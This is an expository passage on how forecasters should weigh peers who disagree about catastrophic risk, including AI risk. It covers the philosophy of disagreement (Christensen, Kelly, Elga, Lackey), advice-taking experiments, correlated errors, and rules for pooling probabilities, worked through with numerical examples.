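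Garfinkel replied that an unusually innovative thinker does not necessarily give more reliable probabilities, and that it matters whether the risk is 5% or 99%. He would give pioneers some extra weight, partly because they have had longer to think. But they may be attached to their theory, and they may have reached it early only because they were overconfident. A sceptic who was later persuaded has at least shown some openness to argument.

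Both men thought Yudkowsky overconfident, but they disagreed about how to adjust for this. Ngo preferred to correct Yudkowsky's estimates first and then give them substantial weight. In Ngo's example, Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind a research programme and everyone else gives them 10%. Halving Yudkowsky's figure to 45% and giving it 30% of the weight produces 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10, or about 20%. That is twice the 10% that someone who ignored Yudkowsky would reach, a difference Ngo considered small given the other uncertainties in funding AI research.

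Another commenter thought the differences could be far larger. If the chance of doom from AI were 99.99%, work to prevent extinction by pandemic would matter in only one world in 10,000, compared with half of worlds if the chance were 50%. Ngo answered that anyone who adopts Yudkowsky's probability should also adopt his view that extra money for AI safety could achieve little.

A forecaster who needs a number has to distinguish good ideas from reliable probabilities, as Garfinkel does. Ngo's correction would help too, but only if the forecaster knows how large it should be. She could learn how often Yudkowsky's 90% claims come true from a complete set of scored forecasts, but not from a handful of examples chosen by a critic or an admirer.

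### Trust without feedback

Without outcomes to show which advisers were right, people can still judge advisers by how often the advisers agree with them. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, argue that people do this and give more weight to agreement on points where they are already confident.

The method works if the judge's and the adviser's errors are independent. On a question with two possible answers, a judge who is right with probability a and an adviser who is right with probability b will agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). A judge who is right 70% of the time agrees with an 80% adviser on 62% of questions and with a 60% adviser on 54%. A judge who treats these agreement rates as accuracy rates underestimates both advisers but still ranks them correctly.

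In Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment, 46 people judged which of two briefly displayed boxes contained more dots, and then heard from one of four virtual advisers. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and the other two 60%. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the rest got no feedback on individual answers. The more accurate advisers had more influence even on participants who got no feedback.

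The second experiment separated accuracy from agreement. In ten encounters with an adviser, a typical participant was right seven times and wrong three times. An accurate adviser who often disagreed corrected an average of 2.5 of the three mistakes, while an inaccurate adviser who usually agreed endorsed 2.5 of them. Participants without feedback rated advisers who agreed more often as more competent, and accuracy had no reliable effect on their ratings. Accuracy still influenced their decisions somewhat, but less than agreement did. Among participants who got feedback, accuracy mattered more, but agreement still raised the ratings.

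In a third experiment, the advisers were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often, but differed in when they agreed. With feedback, participants gave the highest ratings to the adviser who tended to agree when participants were unsure. Without feedback, they gave the highest ratings to the adviser who tended to agree when participants were confident, though these ratings were not significantly higher than those for the adviser with the opposite pattern. In Pescetelli and Yeung's computer simulations, agents separated into groups with a shared bias only when they lacked feedback.

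These were small experiments on a simple visual task, so they don't show how strongly agreement sways experts on catastrophic risk. But experts get no feedback on a forecast for 2100 within their working lives, and those in the same field share many sources. If most of A's colleagues are near 20%, they may seem competent to her partly because they agree with her. She could check who was right on shorter-range questions where she and B disagreed, since B is most useful to her if he is often right when she is wrong.

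### When dissenters share their sources

Suppose nine more forecasters join B at 2%. How much more persuasive the ten should be than B alone depends on whether their errors are independent. An error here is the gap between a person's forecast and the one that the best use of all the evidence would give.

If n opinions have errors of equal variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent opinions would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions:

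m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

At r = 0.5, ten dissenters are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones.

| Correlation of errors (r) | 2 opinions | 10 opinions | 100 opinions | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The correction could change A's decision about the shelter. If she counts herself and the ten dissenters equally, the average is 3.6%, below the 5% at which the shelter is worth building. Counting the ten as 1.8 people raises the average to 8.4%, so she builds it. The same correction applies to her own side: ten colleagues at 20% who share sources to the same degree also count as only 1.8 people, and with ten on each side the average is 11% again.

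A can't estimate r from how closely the dissenters agree. Ten people may say 2% because they reasoned separately to the same answer or because they all read the same report. Past errors are more informative. In the tournament, using the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts, so some errors must have cancelled. But both groups underestimated AI progress, and averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. *Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates* (Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf, 2026) presents a model for correlated forecasts because an earlier method had assumed that forecasters were independent, which they usually aren't.

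When people can list their evidence, they can remove the overlap directly. *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (Babic, Gaba and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining the evidence instead of the probabilities and counting each shared item once. Suppose A forecasts a 20% risk because two of ten comparable situations ended in catastrophe, and B forecasts 2% because two of a hundred did. Ignoring any starting assumptions, the combined estimate would be 4 in 110, or 3.6%, if they had no cases in common. If B's cases included all of A's, it would be 2 in 100, and A should adopt B's forecast.

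If nobody knows how much the evidence overlaps, the method still gives a range. For forecasts p₁ and p₂, with p₁ the lower and equal amounts of evidence behind them, the combined probability lies between p₂/(2 − p₁) and (p₁ + p₂)/(1 + p₂). For A and B, the range is 10.1% to 18.3%. The simple average of 11% is near the bottom because most of the evidence behind both forecasts must be cases where nothing went wrong. If A and B know many of the same uneventful cases, averaging counts those cases twice and understates the risk.

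Babic and colleagues assume that everyone would begin from the same prior if they had no evidence. If A and B have different priors, or read the same evidence differently, counting cases can't determine whose judgment deserves more weight.

### Setting unequal weights

When A knows how much evidence each forecaster has, and little of it overlaps, she can weight each forecast in proportion to the evidence behind it. Babic and colleagues show that their method then reduces to an ordinary weighted average. If her forecast is based on ten cases and B's on a hundred, hers gets one eleventh of the weight and his gets the rest.

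When the difference lies in skill, the weights should depend on the size of each person's likely errors. Suppose A has reason to think that B's errors are typically one and a half times as large as hers. If their errors are independent, weighting each forecast in inverse proportion to its error variance minimises the expected squared error. A's forecast then gets 69% of the weight and B's gets 31%, which makes the combined forecast 14.5%.

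Correlation between their errors reduces B's share further. With error sizes σ_A and σ_B and correlation r, A's best weight is

(σ_B² − rσ_Aσ_B) / (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B)

If the correlation between their errors is r = 0.5, A's weight is 86% and the combined forecast is 17.4%. At r = 0.67, B's weight falls to zero and his opinion adds nothing to A's, though he may still be a competent forecaster. If their errors were the same size, the formula would give each half the weight at any correlation below 1.

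A rarely knows these quantities well enough to rely on the formula. Equal weights are a sensible starting point, and she should move away from them only as far as her evidence supports. The 2025 accuracy study gives little reason to rank either experts or superforecasters as a group above the other. It gives more reason to favour experts on how fast AI will improve, but four related results can justify only a modest adjustment.

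Because two people can be peers on one question but not on another, A may want to set the weights separately for each part of the problem. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a dangerous technology arrives and a 40% chance of catastrophe if it does, while B's figures are 20% and 10%. If she gives her own estimate two thirds of the weight on arrival and half on catastrophe, the combined figures are 40% and 25%, for an overall risk of 10%.

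Ngo's objection to borrowing isolated estimates applies here. B may put the danger at 10% because he expects the technology to arrive late, after people have had time to prepare. Combining his 10% with A's earlier arrival date would misrepresent his view. A should ask him how dangerous the technology would be if it arrived when she expects, and use that answer instead.

She can also check whether the exact weights matter. A weighted average of her forecast and B's stays above the 5% threshold for building the shelter as long as her own forecast gets more than a sixth of the weight. So she can build it without settling whether B deserves a third of the weight or half.

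## The arguments for moving and for holding

If A gives any weight to B's forecast, she assumes that a peer's disagreement is a reason to change her own, which philosophers dispute. Suppose A has confirmed that she and B are forecasting the same catastrophe and have read the same reports, and that nothing she knew about B beforehand suggests he is a better or worse judge than she is. Conciliationists think she should move from her forecast of 20%, while steadfast philosophers think she may be entitled to keep it.

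### The argument from symmetry

The oldest argument for moving is that A and B are in the same position. Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, finds it in the ancient Greek sceptics and in the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Sidgwick thought that a person whose judgment conflicts with someone else's should fall back to neutrality, unless they have more reason to suspect the other person of error than themselves. A could put the argument like this:

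1. At least one of us has misjudged what the reports support.
2. Leaving aside the disagreement itself, I have no more reason to suspect B of the mistake than to suspect myself.
3. If I have no more reason to suspect B, I should not favour my forecast over his.
4. So I should move toward 2% until I no longer favour my own forecast.

B can reason the same way and raise the forecast from 2%. Richard Feldman, whom Kelly quotes, similarly concluded that you should suspend judgment about a belief when someone just as sensible and careful as you has studied the same information and disagrees.

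One way to resist the equal weight view is to deny that either person has made a mistake. Kelly imagines two people with the same evidence, one 70% confident in a hypothesis and the other slightly less, who each regard the other's figure as reasonable. Neither seems to have a reason to change. To rule this case out, a supporter of equal weight must accept the *uniqueness thesis*, that a body of evidence supports exactly one level of confidence in a claim. Kelly finds the thesis most plausible when the only options are belief, disbelief and suspended judgment, and much less plausible for exact probabilities.

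Christensen answers with the case of two doctors who have examined a gravely ill patient. Two theories could explain the symptoms, one of which is simpler while the other fits the data better. The first doctor gives the simpler theory 65% and the second gives it 35%. The treatment based on that theory is excruciating. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for the first doctor to admit that the evidence supports both figures equally well, and then order the painful treatment only because 65% is his own. A would be in much the same position if she spent money on the shelter while conceding that 2% was just as well supported.

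He adds that the range of opinions a body of evidence can support has limits. Two experts might reasonably reach 19% and 20% from the same reports, but perhaps not 2% and 20%, so a tenfold gap is some evidence that somebody has made a mistake. The range could still be wide for a risk with few precedents, because estimates depend so much on starting assumptions, but the objection justifies small differences much better than large ones.

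### Setting aside the disputed reasoning

A might instead reply that the symmetry no longer holds, because the reports support 20% and B said 2%, so B made the mistake. In Christensen's restaurant example, this reply would let the diner who calculated $43 dismiss the friend who calculated $45, on the grounds that the answer is $43. It would equally let the diner dismiss 17 friends, all experts at mental arithmetic, who agreed on $45. Christensen calls dismissing them grossly irrational, even if $43 later proves correct.

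To block such replies, he proposes what philosophers now call the *independence principle*. Under this principle, when you judge how likely a dissenter is to be right, you should not rely on the reasoning that led you to your own view. He compares the diners to two friends whose equally reliable watches read 4:10 and 4:20. Nobody would trust a watch more just because it was on their own wrist.

Under the principle, A can still discount B's forecast for many reasons. Parents tend to overrate their children, so Christensen can discount a mother's certainty that her child is the school's best violinist without relying on his own opinion of the child's playing. Similarly, A can discount B's forecast if B sells the product whose safety he is judging, or if he wrote the forecast after a night without sleep, but not on the grounds that 2% seems too low to her.

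*From Independence to Conciliationism* disputes the view, held by many philosophers, that independence leads directly to conciliation. The inference has a gap because A could rate B as her equal without relying on her own reasoning and still deny that this rating settles what she should forecast. Christensen fills the gap with a separate principle: the better A's error explains the disagreement, compared with B's, the further A should move toward B's forecast.

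He supports that principle with another version of the doctors example. Suppose his colleague is known to be slightly more reliable than he is. A patient would want him to act on the colleague's diagnosis, so he should move more than halfway toward her view. If a slight difference in reliability justifies moving more than halfway, he sees little reason why equal reliability should justify moving less than about halfway.

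Christensen (2018) concedes that independence principles are problematic in several ways. An obvious difficulty is how much to set aside. A's opinion of B's ability may rest partly on his earlier arguments about technology, some of which may overlap with the reasoning behind her 20%. She has to set aside enough to avoid assuming that she is right, but keep enough to judge him by.

### Elga's argument against downgrading a peer

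Elga's version of equal weight depends on the probability A would have given in advance that she would be right if she and B disagreed. For a probability forecast, "right" can mean the forecast that the reports best support. If one of the two forecasts is right in that sense, an advance probability of 50% moves her to 11%. An advance probability of 80%, as when heat muddles B, moves her to 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2%, or 16.4%.

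His argument for this view supposes that A may favour herself and derives an absurd result:

1. Suppose that whenever A and B disagree, A may be 70% confident that she is the one who is right, simply because the opinion is hers.
2. Then after many disagreements she may be almost certain that she has the better record.
3. But nobody has checked any of the answers, so she has learned nothing about which of them is better.
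4. So A may not favour herself in the first place.

If A treated 20 such disagreements as independent, she would be 95% sure that she had been right more often than B. Philosophers call this reasoning *bootstrapping*. It is illegitimate even if A is the better forecaster, because she can't learn that by comparing her answers with B's. Elga uses a similar argument against giving a peer more than half the weight.

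The best reply is that A can do more than compare answers. Unlike two spectators who disagree about which horse won, A and B still have the reports to inspect. If A goes through B's reasoning and finds that he counted one safeguard twice, she has evidence against his forecast that is independent of their disagreement. If she keeps finding such mistakes, she should stop treating him as a peer.

Kelly adds that A can think she did better on this occasion without thinking she is better in general, since equally good chess players don't always draw. This is a fair answer for a single disagreement, but it is less convincing after 20 if A has concluded each time that she did better. To answer Elga's objection, she needs to identify mistakes that B would acknowledge or a third person could confirm.

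### When the reports support one side

Kelly's early argument for holding starts from the evidence itself:

1. What A and B should forecast depends on what their evidence supports.
2. If A has read the reports correctly, they support 20%.
3. B's opinion doesn't change what the reports support.
4. So A may stay at 20%, and B should join her there.

Elga calls this the *right reasons view*. On this view, A is entitled to hold her forecast because she evaluated the reports correctly, but B is not entitled to hold his, however confident he feels.

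Kelly defends holding by comparing actual disagreement with disagreement that might have happened. If a tyrant had killed everyone who would have disagreed with A, the case for 20% would be no stronger. Kelly sees no reason why an actual dissenter should move her if merely possible ones don't. He thinks she should worry about the strength of the arguments for 2%, which she has already considered.

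Christensen replies that A always knew she might have misread the reports, but meeting a capable person who reached 2% makes it more likely that she did. To use invented numbers, say A was 80% sure that she had read the reports correctly. She thinks a peer would give a forecast as low as 2% one time in ten if she had, and four times in ten if she hadn't. Once she hears B's forecast, her confidence in her reading should fall to 50%. A merely possible dissenter has no such effect. The tyrant's survivors give her no reassurance either, since they would all have agreed with her whether or not she was right.

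A different worry is that A counts the reports twice if she also counts B's opinion of them. Kelly compares B's opinion to a driver's age. An insurer that knows only that a driver is a teenager should charge more, but if it knew how recklessly this teenager drives, it should ignore the age. Perhaps A, who has read everything B has read, should likewise ignore B's opinion. Kelly doesn't consider this argument decisive. One weakness in the comparison is that the insurer knows the facts about the driver, while A has only her own reading of what the reports support, and the disagreement casts doubt on that reading. Matheson (2009) also defends conciliation against these objections in *Conciliatory views of disagreement and higher-order evidence*.

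The hardest case for the right reasons view involves no dissenter. Christensen imagines a doctor who has calculated a patient's drug dose, and then learns that someone has given her a different drug that causes 99% of people to make mistakes in such calculations. She may be among the other 1% and have the correct dose, but she should still have someone check it, because she can no longer be confident in it. On the right reasons view, it is hard to explain why she should worry if she calculated correctly.

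### When A is right and neither can tell

By 2010, Kelly no longer thought that a correct reading entitled A to ignore B. He imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and shows the proof to several colleagues, one after another. The proof is sound, but each colleague independently rejects it. Kelly thinks she would be unreasonable to remain practically certain. And if the rejections together should reduce her confidence, the first should have reduced it a little.

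He still rejects equal weight. On his *total evidence view*, what A should forecast depends both on the reports and on what she and B made of them. Suppose the reports do support 20%. A has read them correctly and B has underestimated their force, but both have rechecked their work, both feel equally sure, and neither can find the other's mistake. The views then give different results:

| View | Where A should end up | Where B should end up |
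|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | 11% | 11% |
| Right reasons | 20% | 20% |
| Total evidence | between 11% and 20% | the same figure as A |

The total evidence view doesn't give an exact figure, but A and B should still arrive at the same one, because after their conversation they have the same evidence (the reports and the two original forecasts).

Kelly's main objection to the equal weight view is that it ignores the evidence behind the peers' opinions. In one of his examples, the evidence supports 30% confidence in a hypothesis, but one peer gives it 70% and the other 90%, and after comparing notes they settle on 80%. Both have badly misjudged the evidence, yet on the equal weight view 80% is now reasonable and anything lower would be unreasonable. Kelly adds that if opinions alone determine what two peers should believe, they should also determine what one person should believe, so a lone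 forecaster would be justified in whatever number she wrote down.

A conciliationist can answer that splitting the difference corrects only one kind of mistake. The peers at 80% have responded properly to each other but not to their evidence, so their forecast still isn't reasonable. Kelly rejects this answer because it implies that if A and B both moved to 11%, A's forecast would be reasonable and B's would not, even though they would have the same forecast and the same evidence. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* calls Kelly's challenge ingenious but maintains that equal weight or something close to it has to be correct.

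Christensen accepts that the two peers are not in exactly the same position. If neither moves, B has made two mistakes: he misread the reports, and he ignored evidence that he had misread them. A has made only the second mistake. B's opinion gave A misleading evidence, but people should follow their evidence even though it sometimes misleads them.

What matters most for a forecaster is which of these rules she can follow. "Stay at 20% if you have read the reports correctly" doesn't help A, because B would think he was following the same rule by staying at 2%. Suppose the evidence supports the higher forecast in half of such disagreements and the lower one in the other half. Not knowing who is right then raises a forecaster's average Brier score, but always moving to 11% halves that increase compared with always staying put.

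The total evidence view could improve on this if people can sometimes tell when they have read the evidence correctly. Kelly thinks that people who reason well usually can. If A's sense that her reading was sound picked out the better forecast 60% of the time, even against a peer who felt just as sure, she should move to 12.8% instead of 11%. People can learn how reliable that sense is in arithmetic by checking their answers, but nobody has been able to test it on forecasts of a catastrophe decades away, so A has little basis for putting its reliability much above 50%.

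### Lackey's middle position and extreme disagreement

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey holds that whether you should move or hold depends on how well justified your confidence was before you learned of the disagreement. Barker's *Disagreement and Deep Disagreement* discusses this *justificationist view* alongside the total evidence view. If someone you had considered a peer sincerely denied that two and two make four, you could keep your belief, because you know that you aren't joking, drunk or ill and can't be nearly as sure of this about the other person. If your belief had only modest support, a peer's disagreement should change it substantially.

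A's 20% forecast rests on a few imperfect precedents and some debatable assumptions, so on Lackey's view A should revise it substantially. Knowing her own state of mind gives A little reason to favor her own forecast, because sober and sincere people often disagree about such questions.

Christensen reaches a similar verdict on extreme cases for a different reason. Suppose his friend says that each diner owes $450, which is more than the whole bill. Christensen thinks he can dismiss this figure because he has checked it against the total, not because he is confident in his own answer. That check is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and he has good reason to think his friend didn't make it.

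His lottery example shows why high confidence alone is not enough to justify holding firm. Each of a million tickets carries three numbers, whose sum is the number entered in the draw. He adds up the numbers on his friend's ticket and finds that it has lost. Since almost every ticket loses, he can be 99.9999% confident that he is right. His friend does the same sum and finds that she has won. Unless she is joking, his confidence should fall sharply, because they now disagree about a sum that either of them could have got wrong. Lackey could agree, since his confidence in the sum itself was never that well justified.

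Elga handles such cases with his advance question. One friend calculates that each person owes $28 for a meal, and the other gets $280, which the first finds insane. Before the meal, she could have said that if she ever found a friend's answer insane, she would probably be right. But if the friend finds $28 equally insane, and each of them has had to back down about half the time in many earlier disputes of this kind, she should return to 50% confidence that she is right.

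Forecasts that contradict one another are the equivalent of a share larger than the bill. If B gives the catastrophe a 2% chance by any route but gives one particular route 5%, A can reject the set without relying on any of her grounds for 20%. She should then ask him which figure he would correct, because his considered forecast may be 5% or more. If B gives only the 2% figure, there is no such contradiction. If A finds that figure absurdly low, she should remember that B may find 20% absurdly high.

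### Disputes that spread across a whole field

If the equal weight view applied to every controversy, its supporters might have to suspend judgment on most questions in politics and philosophy. Elga calls this the problem of spinelessness. He replies that the parties to such disputes seldom count each other as peers.

Elga imagines Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have already argued about whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how much rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of this. So even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion itself, she doesn't think Beth is as likely as she is to be right about it. Elga also allows that if Beth has been wrong often enough on related questions, her disagreement should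 make Ann more confident.

The dispute about AI risk has the same structure, because the two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration also disagreed about related questions, such as how often AI would develop dangerous goals. A concerned participant could conclude that the sceptics were wrong about all of these questions, and so were not her peers on catastrophe. This would help explain why so few people changed their forecasts.

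Disagreement on related questions is a weaker justification for holding, because nobody has yet checked the answers to most of those questions either. If A downgrades B because he disagrees with her about dangerous goals, and nothing else supports her side of that question, she is still bootstrapping, only less directly. B can downgrade her in the same way, and both would then keep their forecasts for as long as they disagreed about related questions.

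It is better to judge whom to trust by related questions whose answers are known. The experts' better forecasts of AI benchmark scores give A some reason to trust them more than superforecasters on the pace of AI. Her opinion that the superforecasters are also wrong about what goals AI systems will have is not an independent reason to trust them less. If she has almost no evidence left after setting aside every open question, she has no firm grounds for calling herself B's superior, though she may have none for calling him a peer either.

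Elga's reply also gives A no reason to dismiss disagreement from people she does respect. If 99 of them have each studied the question independently and disagree with her, he thinks their judgment should far outweigh hers, just as it would in arithmetic.

### Does conciliation undermine itself?

Many capable epistemologists reject the conciliatory view, and by the view's own standard this gives anyone who accepts it a reason to become less confident in it. Critics conclude that nobody can hold the view steadily, because people who follow it more closely will have to give it up sooner.

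Kelly's early view avoids this problem, since he could consistently hold it while ignoring the many philosophers who rejected it. He gives this advantage little weight. He points out that if he one day gave in to his critics, he could congratulate himself just as easily, because he would then think that yielding was the rational response.

The charge doesn't show that conciliation is false. Following good advice can sometimes mean doubting it. For example, a doctor who follows a sound rule about getting second opinions might get one on the rule itself. In an interview with 3:16 AM, Christensen says he is significantly less confident in conciliation than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists endorsed it, but admits he suspects he is still a bit more confident than it allows.

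Suppose the philosophers' dispute leaves A undecided between moving to 11% and staying at 20%. One simple way to act on that doubt is to weight the two answers equally, which gives 15.5%. She would then move less than a convinced conciliationist, but under this approach she would stay at 20% only if she were certain that the conciliationists were wrong.

### Keeping the forecast but holding it less firmly

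The philosopher Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen has proposed instead that evidence that A may have reasoned badly should leave her confidence at 20% but reduce its *resilience*, meaning how well it withstands new evidence.

*The Mix Matters* (Justin, Šešelja and colleagues) gives the example of two people who both expect a method to succeed half the time. One has seen 10 successes and 10 failures, and the other has seen 10,000 of each. A few more results could noticeably change the first person's estimate but would barely change the second's.

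A could treat her 20% forecast as if it came from 20 catastrophes in 100 comparable situations, or from 2 in 10. If five more situations pass without a catastrophe, her forecast falls to 19% in the first case and about 13% in the second. After meeting B, she could switch from the first to the second, which would leave her forecast at 20% today but make it much more responsive to new evidence.

Keeping a forecast but making it less resilient appeals to anyone who thinks that B's opinion bears on A's reasoning and not on the catastrophe. It also avoids the awkward result of averaging, where A and B end up at 11%, a figure neither has an argument for. Lower resilience suits a forecaster who can wait for more evidence, but it doesn't change what A should do now. At 20% she builds the shelter and at 2% B doesn't, however loosely they hold those forecasts. This matters for the doctor who may have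 taken the judgment-distorting drug. If she stayed as confident in the dose as before, she would have no more reason than on any other day to consult a colleague who could tell her the correct dose.

### The modesty dispute of 2017

In 2017, two writers in the effective altruism and rationalist communities argued about the same choice as a rule for everyday thinking. One of them, Gregory Lewis, defended *epistemic modesty* in an essay. This is the policy of treating your own opinion as one among many and usually deferring to the experts. Lewis allowed people to keep and report an independent impression, so long as they acted on an all-things-considered forecast that gave their own view no special weight.

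Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He argued that institutions often reward experts for something other than being right, and that an outsider who understands those incentives can sometimes see where the experts will fail. In his best-known example, he sided with economists who thought the Bank of Japan's monetary policy was far too tight, partly because he believed the bank's officials had little to gain personally from getting it right.

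An argument from incentives can satisfy the independence principle, because A could judge a bank's incentives before forming any opinion on interest rates. But she would have to examine her own incentives as closely. Lewis warned against explanations of the experts' errors that apply equally to the person offering them. The example also supports Yudkowsky less than it first appears, since he was choosing between groups of economists rather than disagreeing with all of them.

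The philosophers' arguments favour Lewis more as the number of independent dissenters grows. Kelly rejects giving two peers' opinions equal weight, but he thinks that in a large enough group the members' opinions will outweigh the original evidence almost completely. Yudkowsky's position is strongest when the experts' opinions are not independent, or when an outsider can identify the cause of their errors without first assuming that they are wrong.

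A common complaint about modesty is that a field would stop progressing if everyone deferred. Justin and colleagues point out that arguments like this confuse belief with inquiry. A scientist can suspend judgment on a hypothesis because a peer rejects it, yet keep gathering evidence for it. Likewise, A could spend years investigating the mechanism behind her 20% while giving 11% to anyone who asked for a forecast.

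### What A can act on

Feldman (2009) came to think that the only true general principle about how to respond to disagreement is that people should follow their evidence. Douven, whose simulations Justin and colleagues re-examine, also doubts that there is a general answer. A can still ask whether particular facts about her dispute with B make it more or less likely that she is wrong.

An expert has most reason to move toward another expert's forecast if they worked from the same material by similar methods, and both have rechecked their reasoning without finding the mistake. That reason is stronger if their track records are equal. If neither has a relevant record, she still has no grounds to favour her own forecast. She should move further if more experts disagree with her, provided they reached their forecasts separately.

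She has reason to hold, or to move only a little, if she can point to a specific mistake that a neutral reader would recognise, such as the safeguard that B counted twice. The same is true if B, unlike her, was tired or had a stake in the answer. If part of her forecast is much better supported than the rest, she can keep that part and compromise on the others. And if she already allowed for opinions like B's when she settled on 20%, she shouldn't move again for the same reason.

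Her confidence in her 20% forecast should count for little, because B may be just as confident in his 2% forecast. Thinking of more arguments for 20% after hearing his forecast does not help her either, unless she has looked equally hard for arguments against it.

A and B can make a routine of Elga's advance question. Before exchanging forecasts, each writes down how likely they think it is that their own reading will be the better one if the forecasts turn out to be far apart, and which discoveries would change that answer. This makes it harder to invent a reason for discounting the other person afterwards. It also shows B that to refuse to build the shelter, he would have to be at least 83% sure that his own reading is the better one, since giving A's forecast more than a sixth of the weight is enough to justify building it.

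## Rules for how far to move

If A decides to give B's forecast the same weight as her own, she still doesn't know which number to adopt. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) takes the core of the equal weight view to be that the result should depend only on the two probabilities, not on who holds which. The plain average meets that condition, but so do many other rules. Depending on the rule and its assumptions, 20% and 2% can combine into anything from 0.5% to 34%.

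The standard examples are symmetrical, so they don't show that the choice of rule matters. Christensen's meteorologists forecast a 55% and a 45% chance of rain, and any rule that treats the two people alike, and treats rain and no rain alike, gives 50%. Easwaran and colleagues think such cases have misled philosophers into equating equal weight with averaging. A's and B's forecasts are both well below 50%, so the choice of rule matters for them.

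### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

Taking the plain average moves both A and B to 11%. Statisticians call this *linear pooling*. According to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, it is the most common method in meteorology, economics and medical diagnosis. It also often outperforms more complex methods, which tend to fit noise in past data.

The main alternative is to take the *geometric mean* of the odds. A's odds are 1/4 and B's are 1/49. The square root of their product is 1/14, which corresponds to a probability of 1/15, or 6.7%. A's odds fall by a factor of 3.5 and B's rise by the same factor, so the two experts move equally far in proportional terms.

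The geometric mean is much more sensitive to extreme forecasts than the plain average. If B had said 0.02% instead of 2%, the plain average would still be about 10%, but the geometric mean would drop to 0.7%, well below the 5% at which the shelter is worth building. That drop is appropriate if B has very strong evidence of safety, but if he is merely overconfident, the geometric mean gives him close to a veto over the shelter.

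The forum post *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends the geometric mean for experts' all-things-considered forecasts, because it did better than the plain mean and the median in two large evaluations. It also advises leaving out badly calibrated outliers where possible. The theoretical case for the geometric mean is less settled. Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Geometric Pooling* examines two arguments for it, objects to one and amends the other. A has no evaluation like those two to consult for catastrophes decades away.

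The same post recommends the plain mean when the forecasts come from models with incompatible assumptions, such as two routes by which transformative AI might arrive. This is because if A thinks each of two such models has a 50% chance of being right, and one gives 20% and the other 2%, her probability has to be 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2%, which is 11%.

### Combining separate evidence

Both averages always fall between the two forecasts, which can be a mistake if A and B have different evidence. Suppose they started from the same probability and then investigated separately, instead of reading the same reports. A can now learn something from B's forecast about evidence she hasn't seen, and she should add that to her own evidence.

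How much it adds depends on the *likelihood ratio* of his evidence, meaning how many times more probable that evidence is if the catastrophe will happen than if it won't. Bayes' theorem then gives the combined forecast:

1. Before investigating, A and B both have odds O₀.
2. A's evidence has likelihood ratio L_A, so her odds become O_A = O₀ × L_A. B's become O_B = O₀ × L_B.
3. Anyone who knows O₀ can therefore recover the strength of their evidence, since L_A = O_A / O₀ and L_B = O_B / O₀.
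4. If the two bodies of evidence are independent, someone who had both would multiply the starting odds by both ratios, reaching O₀ × L_A × L_B.
5. Substituting from step 3 gives combined odds of O_A × O_B / O₀.

Independence in step 4 means that A's evidence makes B's neither more nor less likely, both given that the catastrophe will happen and given that it won't.

For A and B, O_A × O_B is 1/196, so everything depends on where they started:

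| Shared starting probability | A's evidence multiplies the odds by | B's evidence multiplies the odds by | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24.8 | 2.0 | 34% |
| 2% | 12.3 | 1 | 20% |
| 5% | 4.8 | 0.39 | 8.8% |
| 20% | 1 | 0.08 | 2% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.5% |

If both forecasters started at 1%, both found evidence that the catastrophe is coming. B's 2% is lower than A's 20%, but it is twice his starting probability, so it supports her view and she should raise her forecast above 20%. If they started at 50%, both found evidence against the catastrophe, and the combined forecast is lower than either of theirs. The combined forecast lies between the two only when the starting probability does. A should build the shelter if they started below about 8.8%.

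Christensen describes a doctor in the same position. She is 97% confident in a drug dose and learns that an equally qualified colleague, working independently, is 96% confident in it. Averaging would make her slightly less confident, even though her colleague's opinion supports her own. The rule proposed by Easwaran and colleagues would raise her confidence to almost 99.9%. They call this effect *synergy*, meaning that the opinions reinforce each other and move confidence beyond the range they started in.

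If the forecasters began from different probabilities, exchanging evidence may not bring them together at all. Suppose A started at 5% and B at 1%. A's evidence multiplied her odds by 4.8, raising her to 20%, and B's evidence doubled his odds, raising him to 2%. After the exchange, A should double her odds, which takes her to 34%, and B should multiply his by 4.8, which takes him to 8.8%. Each has now used all the evidence, but A's forecast is still almost four times B's because they started from different probabilities.

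### The multiplicative rule

Easwaran and colleagues propose multiplying the two odds without dividing by anything. They call this rule Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". It gives the same result as the last row of the table, because a starting probability of 50% means odds of 1, and dividing by 1 changes nothing.

They justify it by asking what a listener would have to believe about the forecaster. Suppose B reports in steps of ten percentage points. If the event will happen, the chance that he reports a given figure is proportional to that figure, so he says 90% nine times as often as 10%. If the event won't happen, the pattern reverses. The probability of hearing "90%" is 9/55 if the event will happen and 1/55 if it won't, so hearing it multiplies the listener's odds by nine. A report of 50% is equally likely either way, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

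A perfect Bayesian wouldn't need this shortcut, because she would already have a view on how likely B was to give each possible forecast in each possible state of the world, and would update on the one he gave. But Easwaran and colleagues point out that nobody has such views about a professor they have just met. Even if someone did, the calculation would soon become enormous. With two claims and two advisers who answer in tenths, she would have to assign probabilities to more than 300,000 combinations. They offer Upco as a workable substitute for peers whose evidence probably differs, a weaker notion of a peer than the one philosophers usually apply to disagreement.

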